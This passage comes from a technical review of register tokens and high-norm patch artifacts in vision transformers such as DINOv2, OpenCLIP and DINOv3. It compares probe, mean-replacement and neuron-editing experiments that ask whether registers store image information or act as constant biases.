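Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on the output vectors of DINOv2 ViT-g to see what information the high-norm patches contained. Two probes tested for local information. The first predicted a patch's position in the image. It was right for 41.7% of normal patches and 22.8% of high-norm ones, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal patches and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

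A third set of probes tested for information about the whole image. The researchers picked one patch at random from each image, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to name the image's subject from that patch's vector alone. The table compares the results with those for the [CLS] token.

| Task | [CLS] token | High-norm patch | Normal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 87.3% | 79.1% | 17.1% |
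| Car models | 91.5% | 85.2% | 10.8% |
| Bird species | 91.3% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 99.4% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |

From these results, "Vision Transformers Need Registers" infers that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and recycle their tokens "to store, process and retrieve global information". The probes support the claim about storage. They identified 79.1% of aircraft from high-norm patches, which would be impossible if this model's high-norm vectors were the same for every image. But the probes don't test whether the [CLS] token or any other patch retrieves this information.

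The advantage on ImageNet is surprisingly small given the 62-point gap on aircraft. In the reproduction, high-norm patches of the same model reached 68.3% on ImageNet, almost the original figure, but normal patches reached only 50.0%. The original comparison may therefore have understated the difference, although the classifiers were trained differently in the two studies.

Baxevanakis and colleagues ran all three kinds of probe on six models. In each cell below, the first number is for normal patches and the second is for the 2% of patches with the highest norms.

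| Model | Position accuracy | Reconstruction error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

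The claim that high-norm patches hold global information is well supported in ordinary vision transformers. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, high-norm patches were about 10 points better than other patches for classification and clearly worse for reconstructing pixels. In DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, there was almost no difference in classification.

The evidence on position is less clear. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that OpenCLIP-B supports the original finding, but the probe identified the exact position of its high-norm patches more often than that of its normal ones. When the probe was wrong about high-norm patches, it was usually far off, and its average error of 6.38 patches was worse than the 5.35 it would get by always guessing the centre. This could happen if high-norm patches tend to occur in a few positions. A probe with no other information would then guess one of those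 positions and be either exactly right or far off.

The same explanation could account for PVT-b2's perfect score. Its final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same place, the probe can predict its position without using any information in the vector. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead attribute the score to PVT's convolutions, which mix neighbouring patches and preserve their layout. But normal patches go through the same convolutions, and the probe located only 37.8% of them.

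Labelling the top 2% of patches by norm as outliers also creates an "outlier" group in every model, even where no patch's norm stands out. In DINOv2-S, this group still had less local information than the other patches, so part of that effect doesn't depend on exceptional norms. The same problem affects *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), which disputes what high-norm patches hold and selects the top 2.37% at layer 8 of DINOv2-S.

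The original account mostly fails for hierarchical models. High-norm tokens in Swin-S were slightly better than normal ones at both classification and pixel reconstruction, and those in PVT-b2 were worse at both.

### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues objected only to where the model stored its summary of the image, because a patch that stores the summary loses its own content. They therefore gave the model extra tokens to hold the summary. The Memory Transformer (2020), an earlier language model, had used extra tokens in a similar way to improve translation.

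"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares DeiT-III and OpenCLIP at size B and DINOv2 at size L, each trained with and without four registers. Each cell in the table gives the result without registers, then the result with them. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

| Model | Objects found, VOC 2007 | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth error, NYUd | ImageNet accuracy |
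|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7% / 27.1% | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 84.7% / 84.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% / 37.1% | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 78.2% / 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 35.3% / 55.4% | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 84.3% / 84.8% |

The high-norm patches disappeared from all three models. Object discovery scores more than doubled for DeiT-III and improved greatly for DINOv2, though DINOv2 stayed below the original DINO's 61.9%. The other gains were small.

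With registers, OpenCLIP got slightly worse at object discovery on VOC 2007 and two other collections. Darcet and colleagues explain that they ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, which showed no artifacts even without registers, although the keys and queries did. Baxevanakis and colleagues later found that the high-norm patches of OpenCLIP-B have unusually short value vectors in the last layer, like the sinks in BERT and LLaMA3-8B. This explains why registers had little to repair. It also means that attention in this layer can't pass much information from the high-norm patches to other tokens, regardless of what a probe can read from them.

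One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. Segmentation and depth estimation worked best with a moderate number, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving up to 16. Four registers add less than 2% to the model's computation, and 16 add up to 6%.

The high norms moved from patches to the registers. On the aircraft task, a classifier applied to the single register of a DINOv2 model scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the version without registers. Patches that were already normal barely changed, and the position probe was right for 65.8% of them with registers and 66.3% without. Any benefit to segmentation therefore probably comes from the few patches that had high norms and now hold their own content again.

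The reproduction could test registers only on DINOv2, the one model in its set with published versions of both kinds. It confirmed that they clean up the attention maps of ViT-g, and ImageNet accuracy rose at every size:

| DINOv2 version | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without registers | 81.15% | 84.33% | 86.12% | 86.90% |
| With registers | 81.65% | 84.71% | 86.80% | 87.29% |

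The Small and Base models gained about as much as the Giant, although they had no high-norm patches to remove. The improvement in classification must have some other source, such as the additional tokens or ordinary variation between training runs. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers along with the [CLS] token and the average patch, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points, so the [CLS] token already contains whatever information the registers hold about the image's class.

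### Registers in current models

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2 that Meta released in August 2025, has four registers. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that high-norm patches returned when they scaled the model to about 7 billion parameters without registers. They compared four versions of the model after 150,000 training steps.

| Change to the model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, ADE20k |
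|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 53.2 |
| Four registers | 86.6% | 53.0 |
| Learned key and value in attention | 86.5% | 52.7 |
| Learned constant added to the attention output | 86.3% | 52.2 |

Registers removed the high-norm patches. The learned key and value, which had prevented massive activations in GPT-2, left some high-norm patches. Adding a constant removed the clear outliers but raised norms overall. Siméoni and colleagues chose registers as the best performer, but that holds only for ImageNet, and the unmodified model was slightly better at segmentation. Because the differences were 0.2 points, the reason to use registers in this model is that they removed the high-norm patches.

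Registers kept the patch norms of the 7-billion-parameter model stable, but segmentation still got worse after about 200,000 training steps. The patches were becoming more similar to the [CLS] token and less specific to their location. To counter this, Siméoni and colleagues added a separate loss, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. A few dimensions also grew very large across all patches, as outlier features do in language models, and registers had no effect on them.

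The model in *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes four registers by default, but plain registers lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.09 to 0.24 points compared with having none. The model uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each patch's query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A register that isn't rotated matches some positions better than others. Giving registers their own rotation raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.25 points over having none.

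*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports gains of 0.8% on a video benchmark and 0.3% on ImageNet after adding registers to a model trained on images and captions at industrial scale. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to every input image, uses them to pass information between images, and keeps their final vectors for later tasks, whereas the original design discards them.

Not all vision transformers use registers, however. Wang and colleagues note that SigLIP2 and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL still use an essentially unchanged vision transformer. According to *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), SigLIP2's published versions have no trained registers, and its outliers are much more severe than DINOv2's. Adding test-time registers, which need no further training of the encoder, reduced these outliers. This is possible because, as *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*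 (2025) found in DINOv2, a small set of feed-forward neurons produces the high norms and can be made to produce them in the added registers instead.

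## What register tokens do: storage, bias or both

Darcet and colleagues added register tokens so that vision transformers could store information about the whole image outside the patch tokens, and they used probes to find such information in the registers. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed instead that registers are constant biases that supply the same vectors to attention for every image. They tested this by removing everything in the registers that varies between images.

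### Replacing the registers with their averages

The researchers used four sizes of DINOv2 trained with four registers. They averaged each register's hidden state at every layer over 10,000 ImageNet training images, then overwrote all four registers with these averages after every layer while the model classified images.

| ImageNet accuracy | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original registers | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
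| Registers replaced with averages | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

The largest change was 0.2 points, or 100 of the 50,000 validation images, and in the Base model it was a gain.

MAE models have one extra token, which acts as a register if the classifier uses only the average of the patches. Replacing this token with its mean value left accuracy unchanged at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7% in three model sizes. The two smaller models have no massive activations, so a constant can replace a register even without them.

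In the Giant version of DINOv2, one of the four registers holds all the massive activations and receives most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer. The replacement covered all four registers, so ImageNet classification doesn't depend on image-specific content from the other three either.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested CLIP ViT-L, which has no registers and, starting at layer 13, develops massive activations on patches. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the class description that matches it best. Setting the two largest activations to zero at layer 13 lowered this zero-shot accuracy considerably, while setting them to their averages had almost no effect, as in the language models. But the CLIP test left the rest of each patch's vector unchanged, so it is weaker evidence about stored content than the register test, which replaced whole vectors.

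### Information that is present but not needed

The probes and the mean replacement seem to contradict each other, but they examine different parts of a register's vector. For image x, the vector is

r(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average over many images and δ(x) is the part specific to this image. A linear probe with weights w and constant b computes

w · r(x) + b = w · δ(x) + (w · μ + b)

The part in brackets is the same for every image, so the probe can distinguish images only through δ. Mean replacement removes δ and keeps μ. A register can therefore contain information about the image that a probe can decode, while the model relies only on the register's constant part, μ.

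The description, δ, can also be much smaller than μ. Suppose μ has a length of 500, mostly because of massive activations, and δ has a length of 20 at right angles to it. If normalization scales all dimensions equally, δ is only 4% as long as μ in the input to the next attention block. A probe can give δ large weights and still classify well. The model's own value matrices could also give δ large weights, but they would learn to do so only if it reduced the training loss.

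Mean replacement might not lower accuracy even if the [CLS] token normally reads a register, because [CLS] can also get the same information directly from the patches. The experiment therefore shows that ImageNet classification doesn't need the registers' image-specific content, but not that other tokens never read it. Comparing the [CLS] vectors before and after the replacement would be more sensitive, since accuracy can stay at 87.0% even if the model misclassifies different images.

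### The neurons that create high norms

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces high-norm patches to individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, these patches appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Across 1,000 images, fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the highest-norm patch. The researchers mapped the activity of three neurons and found that they were also active on the other high-norm patches, but almost nowhere else.

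The researchers find such "register neurons" in three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold, which is 75 for OpenCLIP.
2. For every neuron in the layers before the high norms appear, average its activation over the marked patches in each image, and then over all images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

For OpenCLIP, the researchers selected ten neurons from layers up to 5, not the ones they first noticed in layer 6. Editing these earlier neurons also changes the activity in layer 6. DINOv2-L needed more edits, with 45 neurons edited across layers up to 17. Its high norms appear in layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

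The method ranks neurons only by their activity on high-norm patches, so it could also select a neuron that is highly active everywhere. Moving the high norms provides better evidence. The researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. When they chose a single patch, it developed a high norm and attracted the [CLS] token's attention, while the other patches had ordinary norms.

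Editing the same number of random neurons had no such effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' activation values. The effect therefore depends on which dimensions a neuron writes to, as well as how active it is. The register neurons they examined in layer 5 had large output weights in a few shared dimensions, including 408 and 579, much like the "super neuron" in LLaMA2-7B.

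The same technique shows that turning a patch into a high-norm token hides its local content from the rest of the model. CLIP sometimes misclassifies an object when someone has written the name of a different object on it. On about 1,000 photographs of this kind, the text caused a misclassification 50.5% of the time. Moving the high norms onto the patches containing the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text with its average colour (7.6%).

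### Registers without training

The researchers created a test-time register by adding a token filled with zeros to an already trained model and moving the register neurons' activity to it. This removed the high norms from the patches. In DINOv2-L, object discovery on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Segmentation improved from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. Most of the benefit for object discovery therefore comes from removing high norms from the patches, which doesn't require training the model to use a register.

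The test-time register also contained information about the image. The table shows how accurately linear probes classified images from single tokens of DINOv2-L.

| Token | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| High-norm patch | 84.5% | 92.8% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Trained register | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| Central patch | 73.3% | 88.1% |

The added token starts with no image content, so all the information the probe uses must enter it during the forward pass. Initializing it with random values instead of zeros gave almost the same result (84.6%). DINOv2-L was never trained to store anything in such a token, yet the token ended up with a better summary of the image than the central patch did. This summary may be a by-product of attention, since a token that attends to many patches collects a mixture of their values whether or not other tokens later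 attend to it.

Silencing the register neurons without moving their activity elsewhere lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the model depends on something these neurons provide. In an appendix, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* tests whether a constant is enough. It averages the test-time register's key and value over 1,000 images for each head and adds these averages to attention as a fixed key and value. With the register neurons still silent and no register token present, accuracy returned to 71.3% and the high norms disappeared from every layer.

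OpenCLIP therefore needs a constant for this task. The fixed value might add a useful bias, or the fixed key might simply draw attention away from the patches. The second explanation is plausible because Baxevanakis and colleagues found that high-norm patches in OpenCLIP-B have very short value vectors in the last layer. Repeating the test with the fixed value set to zero would help distinguish between these explanations.

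A test with the vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B also suggests that the stored content is expendable. Its language model normally receives all the patches, including those with high norms. The researchers moved the high norms to a test-time register in the image encoder and did not pass that register to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. However, the affected patches presumably regained their local content, which could have made up for the lost global content.

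Trained registers may do more than supply one constant. The researchers approximated the four registers of DINOv2-L with a single token, taking the largest value in each dimension. The single token's contribution to attention outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four. At that similarity, the part of the original contribution perpendicular to the approximation is 55% as long as the whole, so the single token misses a substantial part. The missing part could be image-specific content or other constants that the single token doesn't reproduce.

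### Different registers in image generators

Image generators provide a different kind of evidence, because some of them have no high-norm patches even without registers. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers with and without registers. Some models worked directly on pixels, and others on compressed images or DINOv2 features. The table gives FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

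| Model works on | Smaller model, without / with registers | Larger model, without / with registers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 / 5.30 | 3.52 / 2.69 |
| Compressed images | 10.40 / 9.40 | 2.53 / 2.38 |
| DINOv2 features | 6.58 / 7.48 | 3.91 / 4.44 |

Registers helped the pixel models most and worsened the models that use DINOv2 features. None of these models had clear high-norm patches without registers, so the improvement in the pixel models can't come from removing such patches, as it does in DINOv2. The registers did have high norms when they were added. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that patches can't serve as high-norm tokens because every patch contributes to the loss, whereas registers don't.

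The registers also differed from one another. After the fifth of 12 layers, linear probes classified images with about 90% accuracy from some registers, about 40% from others, and only about 2% from those with the highest norms. Registers with moderate norms attended to distinct parts of the picture, such as a bird, its beak or the jungle behind it, while the attention maps of the highest-norm registers showed no meaningful pattern. Starodubcev and colleagues conclude that some registers absorb large norms and others carry global information.

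With this split, one model could use registers for both storage and bias, but the evidence for the split is indirect. Large values can make a probe hard to train, as they did with the language models in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, so the 2% may understate how much information the highest-norm registers contain. These generators can also take the image's class as an input. If the researchers supplied the class during probing, a probe could recover it even from a register that had gathered nothing from the image.

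The same division doesn't hold in DINOv2, where the high-norm patches are also the ones that store information about the whole image.

The number and position of the registers also give some support to the storage explanation. The next table covers the smaller pixel model after 120 passes through the training data, with layers counted from zero.

| Registers | Layers that use them | FID |
|---|---|---|
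| None | – | 11.1 |
| 4 | 4 to 11 | 8.37 |
| 16 | 4 to 11 | 6.80 |
| 32 | 4 to 11 | 6.45 |
| 32 | 0 to 11 | 11.9 |

Using 32 registers worked better than using four, although one or a few should have been enough if registers only supplied a constant. Adding them at the first layer removed the benefit, and many registers in that model had moderate norms but contained little information that a probe could read. So the models with more informative registers generated better images, as the storage explanation predicts. However, more registers also add computation, and adding them at a later layer changes more than their content.

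Starodubcev and colleagues also trained a generator that could run with or without its registers, and improved its images by exaggerating the difference between the two predictions. This confirms that the registers affect the output. But leaving them out removes both their constant part and their image-specific part, so it doesn't show which part improves the images. Replacing only the highest-norm registers with their averages, and then only the others, would test directly whether the two groups have different roles.

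### Rebuilding images from registers

In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (October 2026), Drexlin, Hense and Dippel report a case in which replacing registers with their averages does cause harm. They trained a decoder network to rebuild images from the output of a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder. Such decoders normally receive only the patches. Adding the four registers lowered FID from 0.521 to 0.472 with DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 with DINOv3.

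The registers mainly added information about the overall appearance of the image. A linear probe given every patch explained 57.3% of the variance in an image's average colour, and adding the registers raised this to 66.3%. The registers made almost no difference for broad variations in colour across the image. A decoder given only the registers recovered some colours and textures but lost most objects. According to Drexlin and colleagues, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2026) had already linked registers in DINO models to lighting, blur and style.

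They then changed only the registers, keeping one trained decoder and all the patches fixed. The error below measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original in structure and texture.

| Registers given to the decoder | Error |
|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.1044 |
| Predicted from the image's patches | 0.1121 |
| Average over the training images | 0.1289 |
| Predicted registers shuffled between images | 0.1333 |

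Using the averages raised the error by about 23%. Registers from other images raised it even more, as we would expect if the decoder uses their content. In another test, the researchers gave the decoder a picture of a dog with the registers from a picture of a red lobster, and the dog's colours and textures shifted towards those of the lobster picture.

This is good evidence that a network can use what registers store. But the decoder was trained to read the registers after DINOv2's own training, so the experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses their content. The information is also partly redundant, because registers predicted from the patches closed about 69% of the gap between using average registers and using the originals. Some of the harm from using averages may come from how the decoder was trained, since a decoder trained without registers can learn to get more from the patches.

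The result fits with the ImageNet experiment. An object's name rarely depends on an image's exact lighting or average colour, so a classifier can do without this information, while a decoder has to reproduce it. Drexlin and colleagues suggest that registers might even help classification by keeping background information out of the other tokens. Mean replacement could miss this benefit, because overwriting a register doesn't return the information to the [CLS] token.

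Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, used information from test-time registers to guide a frozen image generator, and FID improved only from 20.5 to 20.1. They also found that register vectors vary more smoothly than other tokens' vectors, and interpreted this as a sign of broad scene information. But they measured smoothness along the vector's dimensions, not across the picture, and it correlated moderately with smoothness in the picture. Inserting an average register, or one from an unrelated image, would show whether the small gain depends on the register's content.

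### Passing information between images

*VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers to carry information between pictures of the same scene. The model receives several pictures and estimates each camera's position and the distance to every visible point. Each picture has 16 registers. In a quarter of the layers that normally let all tokens from all pictures attend to one another, only the registers can exchange information between pictures. Later layers pass this information from each picture's registers to its patches.

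This change caused no measurable loss of performance and reduced computation in the main part of the network by about 23% during training. A constant register can't carry information from one picture to another, so any useful exchange in those layers must depend on image-specific content. However, patches from different pictures can still attend to one another directly in the other three quarters of these layers, which might have been enough. Removing only the exchange between registers would show how much the registers contribute.

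When the researchers restricted all of these layers to registers, performance dropped considerably. Sixteen registers per picture evidently couldn't carry everything the patches had exchanged directly. Still, if that version estimated camera positions better than a model that processed each picture separately, that would be strong evidence that registers carry information the model uses. The final registers also feed into the component that predicts the cameras, so training can directly reward useful content in them, unlike in DINOv2.

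### Tasks that could settle the question

For DINOv2, a useful next step would be to repeat the mean replacement on tasks other than classification, such as predicting lighting, blur, style and average colour. These tasks suit the test because the decoding experiments found that registers hold information about appearance. The predictions should be read from the [CLS] token or the patches, not from the registers. If replacing the registers with their averages made the predictions worse, other tokens must normally get this information from the registers. Depth estimation and segmentation would show whether individual patches also use it.

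Swapping registers between images would be a useful second test. Replacing a register with an average only removes information, while replacing it with one from another image supplies wrong information. If DINOv2 gets lighting information from registers, giving a daytime image the registers of a night scene should make a probe on the [CLS] token predict a darker scene. If swapping has no more effect than averaging, the model probably doesn't use the registers' content.

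These tests would still not show whether storage helps during training. Siméoni and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared registers with a learned key and value in DINOv3. A more controlled comparison would train two models with the same number of registers and let the registers attend to the image in only one of them. In the other, each register would attend only to itself, so it could provide a constant but not store information about the image.
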